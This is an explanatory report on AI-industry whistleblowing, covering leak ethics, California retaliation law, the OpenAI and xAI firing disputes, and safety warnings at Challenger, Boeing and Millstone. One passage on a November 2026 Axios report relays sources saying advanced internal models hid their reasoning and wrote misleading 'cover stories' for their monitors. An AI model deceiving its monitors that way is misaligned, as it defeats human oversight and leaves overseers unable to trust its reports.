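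Her complaints compared Facebook's internal research with what it had told investors, which turned a concern about harm to users into one about securities law. Her lawyer argued on *60 Minutes* that the Dodd-Frank Act doesn't let companies stop employees from sharing internal documents with the SEC. That was a good argument for what she gave the SEC, but it didn't cover what she gave Horwitz, and the Boeing ruling against protecting leaks to the press was already ten years old. The trade secret immunity wouldn't have covered those documents either. She had also taken about as many pages as Cafasso, though she seems to have chosen them more carefully.

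As far as is known, Facebook never sued her, so no court tested these weaknesses. The company told the Senate it would not retaliate against her for speaking to Congress. Suing a popular witness would also have brought bad publicity and let her lawyers demand more internal documents. An AI developer might not show the same restraint, especially if the documents describe how a model works.

Facebook paused its plans for an Instagram for children that September. The EU and Britain had published their proposals for the Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act before Haugen went public. Her testimony may have strengthened the proposals, but AIWI overstates her role when it credits her with significantly influencing the introduction of both laws. None of her SEC complaints is known to have led to a penalty.

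The documents also show how a leak can mislead. One slide said Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the research covered 12 issues, and that on the other 11, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. The finding about body image was still serious, but readers needed the rest of the study to judge it. In October 2021 Facebook removed most of its staff's access to some internal discussion groups about safety and elections, so employees who had leaked nothing lost access to information about the problems the leak had exposed.

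### What anonymous sources can do without documents

The November 2026 Axios report on unreleased models relied on people's accounts and cited no leaked documents. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading "cover stories" for the people monitoring them. Employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety. One researcher warned that models smarter than people would be able to trick them.

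Readers can't check these claims the way they could check Haugen's slides. "Many employees" might mean a tenth of the staff or half of it, and some of the sources worked outside the two companies. But more than two dozen people are much harder to dismiss than one, and the article included no technical details that attackers could use. The companies also gave useful information in their replies. As Mills quotes them, neither company denied the main claim, and Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

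Sources who described internal test results probably breached their confidentiality agreements. Their protection is mostly practical, because the company may never learn who they are. California law lets journalists refuse to name their sources without being held in contempt, but doesn't stop an employer from firing a source it identifies. If the source then sues for retaliation, the company may be able to demand the source's messages to reporters. Courthouse News reported that a judge in Erhart's case found communications with the New York Times relevant to whether he had revealed confidential information.

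Anonymous sources sometimes provide documents too. One of AIWI's cases involves an internal Meta policy, approved by the company's chief ethicist, that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. When Reuters asked about the policy in August 2025, Meta confirmed it was genuine and said it had removed those passages. The document revealed a specific decision that Meta could reverse immediately, and publishing the document didn't help anyone build a dangerous system.

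### When an unauthorized disclosure may be right

Most philosophical work on leaks concerns governments. In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015), Candice Delmas calls unauthorized disclosure of state secrets a kind of political vigilantism, because the leaker takes over a decision about secrecy that the political system has given to someone else. This is normally wrong, but she thinks a leak can be justified if it reveals serious wrongdoing or policies the public should know about and debate, and the leaker limits the harm.

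The objection that leaking is vigilantism is weaker when the secrets belong to a company than when they belong to a government. Voters never authorized a developer to decide what they may know about the risks it creates, and those risks may harm people who never agreed to them. The employee did promise to keep the secrets, but that promise was presumably never meant to hide a serious danger from the people it threatens.

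This argument is strongest when the protected routes are closed. Suppose the researcher with the poisoning result has told management and the board, and neither will act. California law doesn't clearly protect a report to the authorities, who might be unable to stop the release anyway. Telling the public may then be the only way left to put pressure on the company. A protected route is not closed just because an agency is slow or disagrees with the researcher.

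The case against leaking is stronger in AI than it was at Facebook. A document that proves a model can help poisoners may include the dangerous information, and a description of how a company trained the model may let a rival build a similar one with weaker safeguards. Reporters can remove obviously dangerous details, but few can judge which details of a biology test are harmless. The company may also be unable to correct a misleading document without revealing more secrets.

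Leaks also damage the trust inside a company that safety work depends on. Erhart said BofI had repeatedly told its auditors not to put suspected misconduct in writing, and a company that fears leaks has more reason to do the same. AIWI reports that OpenAI built a tool that uses internal messages and email to identify which employees had access to leaked information. If an Anthropic employee published one of its unredacted Risk Reports, the company would have a reason to let fewer employees read them, and fewer could then notice if the company used redactions in the public version to hide something.

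These harms mostly come from revealing documents and technical details, so an insider with no protected route left should reveal as little as possible. Telling a reporter that the company released a model over its own testers' objections is much easier to defend than handing over the test itself. The insider may breach a contract and lose their job, but the reporter can question the company and look for other sources. Giving a reporter documents is justified only in rarer cases, where the danger is serious, the company is denying it, and a few pages without dangerous details would prove it. Even if a disclosure is morally justified, the insider should expect no legal protection.

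### Why releasing weights and sabotage are different

An employee isn't justified in deciding for everyone to publish a model's weights, even if they think outsiders should be able to study the model or don't trust one company with so much power. Those are real arguments for publishing weights, and some developers do publish theirs. But whoever downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. The unilateralist's curse also applies if many people have access to the weights, because it takes only one person who misjudges the risks to publish them.

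Releasing the weights is also a poor way to escalate a concern. The insider could show a regulator the dangerous behavior without giving everyone the model, and publication doesn't refer the decision to someone with the authority to fix the problem. If the insider thinks the model is too dangerous for the company to release, publishing it causes the harm they wanted to prevent. Publishing a working jailbreak for weapons instructions has the same flaw. Security researchers usually tell the developer first and allow time for a fix, then publish a description that leaves out whatever attackers could still use.

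Posting a frontier model online also carries a greater criminal risk than an ordinary leak. Federal law provides up to 15 years in prison for people who take or share a trade secret without authorization, intending or *knowing* that this will benefit a foreign government. A prosecutor could argue that anyone who posts a frontier model knows foreign governments will download it.

Sabotage includes deleting data, corrupting a training run or secretly weakening a model. Permission to use a computer system is no defense, because the federal anti-hacking law separately punishes intentional damage, with up to ten years in prison. BofI accused Erhart of breaking this part of the law by deleting hundreds of files from his work laptop. The jury rejected that claim with the others, but an insider who deletes files risks appearing to conceal wrongdoing.

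Predicting that a model will cause a disaster next year would not excuse an insider's sabotage in an American court. The best argument for sabotage is that damaging property is a small wrong compared with letting people die, and courts do sometimes excuse a crime that prevents a greater harm. But the harm must be imminent and the person must have had no reasonable legal alternative, and this insider can't meet either condition. Even if disaster seems hours away, the right step is to use an authorized emergency stop or call someone who can.

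Sabotage may also make the danger worse. A corrupted training run can produce a model that behaves in ways nobody expects, and a falsified test can hide a fault that the next team would have caught. Because sabotage has to be secret to work, nobody can check the saboteur's reasoning beforehand or learn from it afterwards. The company may restart the run from a backup and give its safety staff less access. An engineer who openly refuses to work on the model avoids these problems and can still explain the danger to anyone with the power to stop it.

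## Retaliation and how it is proved

Retaliation is harmful treatment of a person because that person raised a concern. An angry manager can retaliate against an insider who openly reports a danger or refuses to work on a model. Employees can usually show that they spoke up and that something bad then happened to them, so the dispute is nearly always about whether one caused the other.

### The forms retaliation takes

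Dismissal is the most visible form, but a company can do a lot of damage without it.

| What happens | Why it is hard to prove | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from a project or from meetings | Projects change constantly at AI developers | A record of the person's earlier role and who took it over |
| Refusal of computing time or access to a model | Most researchers are short of computing power, and limits on access can be real security measures | Earlier requests and the answers to them |
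| A worse review or a smaller grant of shares | Managers use their judgment, and colleagues' figures are secret | Earlier reviews, and colleagues' grants if a court orders the company to produce them |
| Dismissal | The company will give another reason | The reason it gave on the day, compared with later ones |
| Loss of unvested equity | The shares usually lapse automatically when someone leaves | The share agreement and the next vesting date |
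| Loss of a work visa | It follows from the dismissal, so nobody has to threaten anything | Any message that mentions the person's immigration status |

Losing a job can threaten a worker's immigration status, which is a serious risk in AI because so many researchers come from abroad. Someone on an H-1B visa, the usual American visa for skilled workers, normally has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. California treats a threat to report a worker's immigration status as retaliation. But an employee who knows about the 60-day limit may stay silent even if nobody threatens them.

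Subtle forms of retaliation are hard to prove from a single incident. Suppose a manager normally refuses 30% of a researcher's requests for computing time. One refusal the week after a safety report is very weak evidence of retaliation. But if the manager refuses five similar requests in a row, the chance of that happening at the usual rate is 0.3^5, or about one in 400. This calculation assumes that the requests are independent and that computing power hasn't become scarcer for everyone. The researcher also needs a record of earlier requests to establish the usual rate.

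In *Yanowitz v. L'Oreal* (2005), a discrimination case, California's supreme court held that a series of small acts can together amount to retaliation if they materially affect someone's job, though rudeness alone isn't enough.

### The four parts of a claim

An employee suing for retaliation generally has to establish four things:

1. **A protected act.** The employee made a report that the law protects, to a recipient the law recognizes.
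2. **Knowledge.** Someone who influenced the decision knew about the report or suspected it.
3. **Harmful action.** The company dismissed the employee or made the job materially worse.
4. **A causal link.** The report contributed to that action.

A tester who uses an anonymous hotline is less likely to suffer retaliation, but any retaliation is harder to prove because the company can say it didn't know who filed the report. The tester then needs evidence that somebody worked it out, such as a message in which a manager guesses who wrote it.

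California's section 1102.5 also protects employees if the company punishes them because it believes they have reported or may report. SB 53 prohibits retaliation "for disclosing" information and has no similar wording about what the company believes. A covered employee fired the day before a planned report may therefore have a better claim under section 1102.5, provided the report concerned a breach of law.

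### Who has to prove what

SB 53 splits the burden of proof between the employee and the company. The employee must first show by a *preponderance of the evidence*, meaning that it is more likely than not, that the protected report was a contributing factor in the alleged retaliation, though not necessarily the main one. The company must then show by *clear and convincing evidence*, meaning that it is highly probable, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons if the employee had not made the report. LawAI notes that the same rule applies to any employee who sues under section 1102.5 for retaliation over a report that the developer broke SB 53.

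Suppose a jury thinks there is a 60% chance that a tester's report contributed to her dismissal, so she has met her burden of proof. The company says it would have fired her anyway for missing deadlines, and the jury thinks this is 65% likely. That would be enough if the company needed only a preponderance of the evidence, but the company should lose under SB 53, which requires its defense to be "highly probable".

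This is a big improvement on the test that courts use in many other employment cases, which requires the employee to show that the company's stated reason is a pretext. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court rejected that test for section 1102.5. Wallen Lawson, a paint salesman, said he had reported his supervisor for telling him to ruin the tint of slow-selling paint so that the company wouldn't have to buy it back. The company said it fired him for poor sales. The court held that he didn't have to prove this reason false, since a company can have both a legitimate reason and a retaliatory one. The US Supreme Court similarly held in 2024 that whistleblowers suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act don't have to prove the employer meant to retaliate.

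Timing also helps employees prove retaliation. Under section 98.6 of the Labor Code, California presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected acts, including reports protected by section 1102.5. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that it had another reason, or avoid it by waiting more than 90 days.

### What a court can order

An employee can ask for an injunction, a court order that takes effect before the trial. Courts usually require the person asking to show that they will probably win, but SB 53, which FindLaw reproduces, requires only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The judge must also consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from using their rights. The order stays in force during an appeal.

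An early injunction that requires the company to keep someone employed could matter a great deal to a person whose shares vest next month. It is less useful for safety, because the company may still give a tester nothing important to test, and the injunction doesn't delay the model the tester was worried about.

Damages can cover lost pay, lost benefits and emotional distress, and a court can add punitive damages for malicious conduct. For AI staff, lost equity is often the largest part. For example, a researcher paid $400,000 a year who finds an equally paid job after three months loses $100,000 in salary, but might also forfeit $2 million in unvested shares. The company will argue that the researcher might have left before the shares vested, and that any shares from the new employer should be subtracted from the loss.

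SB 53 lets a successful employee recover reasonable legal fees, which makes it easier to find a lawyer. According to LawAI, the civil penalty is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for a breach of SB 53's transparency rules. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a "large" developer, takes in $10,000 about every ten and a half minutes. The prospect of paying damages and having lawyers read executives' messages in court is a much stronger deterrent than the civil penalty.

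An employee has 180 days to file a Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation complaint with the Labor Department, but usually three years to sue under section 1102.5. Employees can recover double back pay under Dodd-Frank, but only if they reported to the SEC before the retaliation.

### Arbitration

Many employment contracts require disputes to go to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury. Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper than a trial, but the hearing is usually private, so other employees may never learn what happened, and the grounds for appeal are very narrow. SB 53 doesn't ban arbitration clauses, and federal law generally requires courts to enforce them.

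A contract signed before a dispute can't force Sarbanes-Oxley claims into arbitration, and Tech Policy Press reports that the main federal AI whistleblower proposals would give their own claims the same protection. Another federal law exempts sexual harassment cases. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit relied on that exemption to let eight former SpaceX employees go to court. They say the company fired them for complaining about Elon Musk's sexually charged posts, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration*. Holland's *Sexual harassment claims can trump SpaceX's arbitration clauses* (2026) reports that the judges split 2-1. Because the decision rests on the sexual harassment exemption, it won't help an engineer whose complaint is only about bioweapons.

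### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the shared document

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, in April 2024. In an interview that June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had sent some board members a memo after what he called a major security incident. The memo argued that the company's protection against foreign espionage was inadequate. He said HR gave him a warning for going to the board.

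The company later investigated him for leaking. By his account, the "leak" was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had checked for sensitive material and then shared with three outside researchers for comment. The company objected to a passage about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said someone told him explicitly that the security memo was the reason he was fired instead of getting another warning.

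OpenAI denied that the security concerns he raised, including those he took to the board, led to his departure, and it disputed many of his other claims. He is not known to have sued, so no court has tested either account.

The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. He admits sharing the document, and a company may discipline someone for sending internal material to outsiders. But if a jury believed that OpenAI fired him rather than warning him because of the memo, it would have to find that the memo contributed to the dismissal and that OpenAI would not have fired him without it. In 2024, section 1102.5 might not have protected the memo in the first place, because weak security wasn't obviously illegal. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights and to follow what they publish, so the same memo could describe a violation of the law today.

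OpenAI gave a similar reason in another dispute in October 2026, when it defended firing three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" (AP, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the three believe the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers also warned that their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* includes OpenAI's response to that warning.

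These dismissals came after SB 53 took effect. If any of the three was a covered employee and had made a protected report, OpenAI might have to meet the clear and convincing standard. If they had only spoken publicly or shared information outside the protected routes, SB 53 would not protect them. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) points out that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents, so the company making the accusation holds most of the evidence about it.

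### The executive who opposed adult content

Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president at OpenAI, opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Tech Policy Press reports that she had also raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, saying she had sexually discriminated against a male employee. Landymore reports in Futurism that she called the allegation "absolutely false" and that OpenAI denied her departure was related to any issue she had raised.

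The timing is consistent with both explanations. A dismissal a few weeks after an objection looks suspicious, but a company can't ignore a discrimination complaint just because the accused person recently criticized a product. Better evidence would be the date of the complaint against her, whether the investigators knew of her objections, and how OpenAI treated other executives facing similar accusations. None of that is public. Tech Policy Press argues that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that other employees will notice this.

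She might also have trouble with the first part of a claim. Section 1102.5 doesn't protect strategic disagreement, such as arguing that a lawful product is a bad idea, but it could protect a warning that the product would break child-protection law. SB 53 had been in force for only a few days, and its protection for reports of danger covers catastrophic risks, not sexual content.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI and SpaceX

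Devin Kim sued xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and its parent company SpaceX in Santa Clara County on June 9, 2026. The following account comes from *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight wrote. He has not yet had to prove its allegations.

Kim joined xAI in April 2024 and was promoted that December. From then on he complained that the company gave safety too few resources, and from January 2025 he warned that Grok could help people make bombs or biological weapons. His supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, allegedly replied that "AI safety is useless." In July 2025 Kim moved to the safety team full time. In August he sent the legal department a report that Grok discriminated against certain racial groups.

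On Friday, September 12, Kim briefed Musk on the work, which he planned to present to the company's leaders the following week. On Monday evening, Ba told him the project was "not working out" and fired him. Kim phoned Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected. HR took Kim's laptop and cut off his access. Hendrycks later told Kim that Ba had kept changing his reason for the firing.

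If a jury believes this, Kim has good evidence of knowledge and causation. Ba had heard the complaints himself, and he decided to dismiss Kim three days after the briefing and just before the presentation. When an employer changes its reasons for a dismissal, juries often conclude that the stated reason is false. The July and August complaints also fall within 90 days of the dismissal, which is probably why Kim sued under section 98.6 as well as 1102.5.

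The defendants can point out that xAI moved Kim onto the safety team during the nine months he was complaining, which would be odd if it wanted to silence him. Kim also says that Musk wanted proper safety testing. A company can still be liable for what one supervisor does, but xAI could argue that Ba ended a project he thought was failing. The defendants will probably question the impartiality of Hendrycks, the most important witness, because he runs the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that made Kim its president shortly before the lawsuit.

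Kim can't use SB 53 because he lost his job on September 15, 2025, two weeks before the governor signed the bill and three and a half months before it took effect. He therefore has to show that he had reasonable cause to believe xAI was breaking some other law, though not that xAI actually broke it. His complaint cites a federal ban on explaining how to make bombs or weapons of mass destruction to someone known to be planning violence, consumer protection law, and a California provision that AI *should* not discriminate. The first requires knowledge about a particular user, and the last reads more like a principle than a command. His most concrete example of evasion is his allegation that Ba misdescribed a coding model in August 2025 to avoid testing required in the EU. Kim does not claim in the complaint that he reported this, so it may support his account of Ba without counting as a protected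 act.

The engineer is asking for lost pay, punitive damages and compensation for equity. He says xAI fired him partly to avoid giving him that equity. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment when he sued, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

The New York City Council questioned SpaceX about the dismissal at a hearing on October 16. SpaceX had missed an earlier hearing and attended this one only after receiving a subpoena, CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* reports. Kim repeated his allegations at the hearing. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that SpaceX's witness, a government relations manager, said she did not know about the firing, and that the council's speaker told reporters she believed the witness was lying. The exchange provides little evidence of why Ba fired Kim.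 As of early December 2026, no ruling, settlement or trial date had been publicly reported.

### What an employer can fairly do

A company can still fire someone who has made a protected report, for unrelated reasons. Under SB 53, even a temporary injunction can't stop a developer from disciplining a covered employee for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim. A company can also reject a report after looking into it, keep managing the person's performance, investigate harassment complaints and look for the source of a leak.

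Courts compare the company's stated reason for punishing an employee with how it behaved before the report. For example, a company might fire an engineer in July, citing missed deadlines, after the engineer reported a skipped safety test in June. Written warnings about deadlines in March and May would make that reason believable, especially if the company has fired others for the same thing. The reason would look invented if the engineer had excellent reviews until June and the first complaint about deadlines came a week after the report. Judges and juries also ask whether the punishment was out of proportion and whether the company followed its usual procedure.

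A company that finds a violation by reviewing every employee's downloads has a stronger defense against a retaliation claim than one that finds it by searching a single person's laptop because of a safety report. Leak investigations can also expose people who did nothing wrong. For example, an investigator using OpenAI's tool for tracing leaks might come across a lawful report.

Managers who want to be fair and to win in court should keep the person accused in a report out of decisions about the person who made it. They should also write down their reasons before acting, since few people believe a reason first given after a lawsuit begins.

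### Preparing before there is a dispute

An insider is best off seeing an employment lawyer before making the report, because its wording and recipient can determine whether the law protects it. The lawyer shouldn't also represent AI companies in similar disputes. A chatbot is a poor substitute, since conversations with it usually aren't privileged and the insider's employer may run it.

The most useful record is a written report to someone with authority, sent through a company system. It shows who knew what and when, and lawyers can later demand the company's copy. The insider can also keep a private log of dates, recipients and responses, without test results or other confidential details. Kim lost his laptop and his access in one evening, so the insider may not be able to reach a log on a work device when it is needed. For the same reason, insiders should talk to lawyers only on their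 own phones and accounts, and never on the company's network.

Insiders should not forward files to themselves in a hurry. Besides the other risks of copying, a company that later discovers it can argue that it would have fired the person for the copying anyway, which may reduce the damages. California employees have a right to inspect and copy their personnel files, which is a safer way to get old reviews. Secretly recording a confidential conversation is usually a crime in California, even if a manager is admitting to retaliation.

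A dismissed employee should ask for the reason in writing. Anyone who signs a severance agreement will probably give up the right to sue. Visa holders also need an immigration lawyer, ideally before they report, because many US work visas allow at most 60 days after a job ends to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country.

Several organizations help with the cost. AIWI offers a free confidential consultation, and its Contact Hub can connect insiders with lawyers who have experience of whistleblowing cases and work for free. It also lists vetted organizations that give legal defense grants to people who raise AI concerns in good faith. The Signals Network offers whistleblowers legal and psychological help, and Psst.org lets technology workers store information securely and find out whether others have the same concern. In Britain, the charity Protect runs a free advice line. Insiders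 should ask any group who funds it, who will see what they send, and whether accepting help commits them to going public.

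## What happened when insiders spoke up in other industries

Even a well-prepared insider has to guess whether a warning will work. AI companies are too new to provide much evidence. But official inquiries have reconstructed warnings in spaceflight, aviation and nuclear power in great detail, and economists have studied hundreds of corporate frauds.

### The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch

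Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's booster rockets for NASA in segments and sealed the joints with rubber O-rings. On some flights, hot gas leaked past the seals. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer on a task force studying the leaks, warned of "a catastrophe of the highest order" six months before the Challenger accident, according to Michigan Public (2026). NASA already knew that a failed seal could destroy the shuttle. It formally restricted launches over the leaks in July 1985, but its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then waived the restriction six times in a row.

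On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F at the next morning's launch. The seals had never flown colder than 53°F, and Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal in time. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed that evening's conference call. Thiokol recommended against launching. Mulloy disputed its reading of the data. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer. Boisjoly and a colleague argued until they saw that nobody was listening, and an executive told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to put on his "management hat". Half an hour later, Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight,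 killing all seven crew members.

On the call the night before the Challenger launch, Boisjoly was asked to quantify the risk and couldn't, although he had been trying to get data on cold rubber since October. NASA's managers also had reason to question the link to cold, because a seal had leaked on a launch at 75°F. But Lund testified that Thiokol, which normally had to show that its rocket was ready to fly, was trying that night to prove that it would fail. Nobody could have proved that, and the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five of the joints held even on the flight that was lost.

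The warning also never reached the NASA officials who made the final launch decision. One manager suggested bringing in more senior officials, but Stanley Reinartz, who ran the shuttle projects office, decided against it. Four top officials, including the launch director, testified that they never heard about Thiokol's objections. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

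Hardy promised before the launch that he would not overrule the contractor, so his promise is more credible than a claim made after the disaster, when officials had an obvious reason to say they would have prevented it. When Thiokol changed its recommendation, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly still opposed the launch, but he felt that he had done all he could and that the decision belonged to management. If he had said on the open line that the engineers hadn't changed their minds, NASA might well have waited.

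Afterwards, company lawyers told the Thiokol witnesses to answer the commission only yes or no. Boisjoly recalls in the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment* that he and two colleagues ignored this advice. One of them was Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, who had kept arguing for a delay after the call. Thiokol reassigned Boisjoly and McDonald. The Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished* reports that a company official denied that this was punishment, but two senators still had doubts. A congressman then proposed barring Thiokol from future NASA contracts. KPBS (2021) reports that the company relented, promoted McDonald to vice president and put him in charge of redesigning the joints. The new joints worked when flights resumed in 1988. Congress could protect McDonald because Thiokol depended on government contracts.

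### Boeing staff before and after the 737 MAX crashes

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused new flight-control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing staff had asked about this failure in emails included in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

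The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees check designs on its behalf. In December 2015, one of these representatives asked whether a single failed sensor could mislead MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight control software. It could, and this was still true when the plane entered service. The following June, another employee asked what would happen if the sensor data was wrong, and a colleague wrongly replied that the software would shut down immediately. The same month, an engineer asked whether repeated activations were a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, but added that the pilot might fight the software and end up badly out of trim, which is what happened in both 737 MAX crashes.

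The representative who raised concerns in 2016 didn't take them to the FAA. Boeing surveyed its representatives that year, and 39% of those who replied said they felt undue pressure. They also had little reason to think the rules required them to speak up. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and judged the result catastrophic. Four representatives knew of the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. No regulation required Boeing to share it.

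These emails look more damning now than they did then, because a project of this size produces thousands of questions. The people who asked the questions in these emails also accepted the answers. An engineer who hears that software will shut itself down safely can ask to see the test that showed it.

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the planes, gave a much more forceful warning. On June 9, 2018, he emailed the head of the 737 program to say that exhausted workers were skipping procedures, and asked him to stop the production line. Pierson testified that he bypassed several levels of management because the problem was urgent. The program head replied the next morning that quality came first, but took more than five weeks to meet him. When Pierson said the military would stop work over such problems, the program head allegedly answered that the military wasn't a profit-making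 organization. Boeing kept raising production, and Pierson retired early that August.

After the first crash, Pierson wrote to the chief executive and spoke to company lawyers, but the company kept the production line running. After the second, he went to federal agencies. His lawyer complained that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, at first ignored Pierson (Havian, 2019). One of its investigators spoke to him on June 26, 2019, more than three months after the second crash. He testified to Congress that December.

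Pierson had not worked on the design and didn't know about MCAS. Boeing told KIRO 7 that the link he suggested between factory problems and the crashes was "completely unfounded". Most of the evidence supports Boeing on this point, because a rested workforce would have built planes with the same MCAS software. But Pierson seems to have been right about the factory. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a new 737 MAX in flight, and investigators found that workers at the same plant had left out the bolts. Pierson (2024) told the Senate that April that the dangerous conditions still existed.

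### Three years of warnings at Millstone

In 1992, George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, found that workers were breaking a safety limit when they refueled one of the reactors at the company's Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut. They were supposed to wait 250 hours after shutdown before moving the hot fuel into a cooling pool. According to Eric Pooley's 1996 article in Time, *Nuclear Warriors*, they sometimes started after 65 hours, which avoided about two weeks of lost production each time.

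Galatis reported this inside the company, then to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and in August 1995 he joined a public petition asking the NRC to act. The NRC's inspector general found that agency staff had known about the practice but had not enforced the limit. The NRC amended the license that November to allow the faster refueling, so the particular danger Galatis reported may have been modest. But the attention led inspectors to find many other places where the plant didn't match its license.

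By the end of March 1996 all three Millstone reactors were shut down, and the NRC required its commissioners to vote before any could restart. It also made the company hire an outside monitor to oversee how managers treated employees who raised concerns, because an NRC review had found years of intolerance toward dissent. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the third never did. The NRC fined the company $2.1 million, but more than two years without the reactors cost it far more. Galatis told Time that he had suffered harassment and retaliation, and he later left the company.

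The NRC's rules give several people a duty or a right to report:

- Plant operators must report emergencies within an hour and many lesser events within four or eight hours.
- Directors and responsible officers of nuclear companies and their suppliers must make sure that the NRC learns of defects that could create a substantial safety hazard. They can face personal penalties if they knowingly fail to do so.
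- Employees of operators, contractors and subcontractors have legal protection when they report a safety concern to their employer or the NRC. They can also refuse to break nuclear safety law if they first explain the problem to the employer.

An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, which can order reinstatement and back pay. The NRC can also fine the company or even suspend its license for the same retaliation, and this doesn't depend on the employee having the money and stamina for a lawsuit. Nuclear workers had most of these protections while Galatis was trying to get an answer, but the protections didn't make anyone answer him.

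### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the TWA crew.

The FAA created the Aviation Safety Reporting System to spread safety warnings. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA has run the system since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in reports, and NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. The FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone unless they concern an accident or a crime.

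People who report also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will not fine them or suspend their license, provided that:

1. the violation was inadvertent;
2. it involved no crime, accident or lack of qualification;
3. the FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years; and
4. they can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days.

The FAA can still record the violation. These limits keep the system from excusing recklessness but leave honest pilots a strong reason to report quickly. NASA has received roughly two million reports. It alerts the FAA and others to hazards that need attention, but it can't order anyone to fix them.

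Nobody can say how many crashes NASA's voluntary reporting system has prevented. Flying became much safer over the same decades for many other reasons, and NASA warns that voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is. The system's main strength is that it collects reports of small mistakes before such mistakes kill anyone. It would have helped Pierson less, because his complaint was about his own management.

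### Thirty famous whistleblowers

Beri and Baker looked for patterns in their 30 famous cases. Half of the whistleblowers went outside their organization first, and over 80% eventually did. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Whistleblowing hurt the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%. The ranges reflect unclear public records in some cases. Only four whistleblowers (13%) tried to stay anonymous, and two of them were later exposed.

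As Beri and Baker explain, the sample includes only people whose reports succeeded, so it can't show how often reporting works or whether reporting to outsiders works better than reporting to managers.

Fame may also inflate the retaliation figure. Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing and 100 of them suffer retaliation. If 10% of those who suffer retaliation become famous, but only 1% of the other 900 do, the famous group has 10 people who suffered retaliation and 9 who didn't. The retaliation rate among the famous cases is then 53%, although the rate among everyone who reported is 10%. The low rate of anonymity probably has a similar cause, since journalists find it easier to write about a named person.

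Even without these biases, a sample of 30 would give the retaliation rate a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The study is better evidence of what insiders may go through than of how often they face retaliation. At least four people in it received death threats. Beri and Baker also cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, half of whom reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

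### Larger studies of corporate fraud

Studies of fraud use much bigger samples. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) traces who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Andrew Call, Gerald Martin, Nathan Sharp and Jaron Wilde, 2018) examines what whistleblowers add to government cases. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Jaron Wilde, 2017) examines how companies behave after an employee complains.

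| Study | Design | Main result | Is it causal? |
|---|---|---|---|
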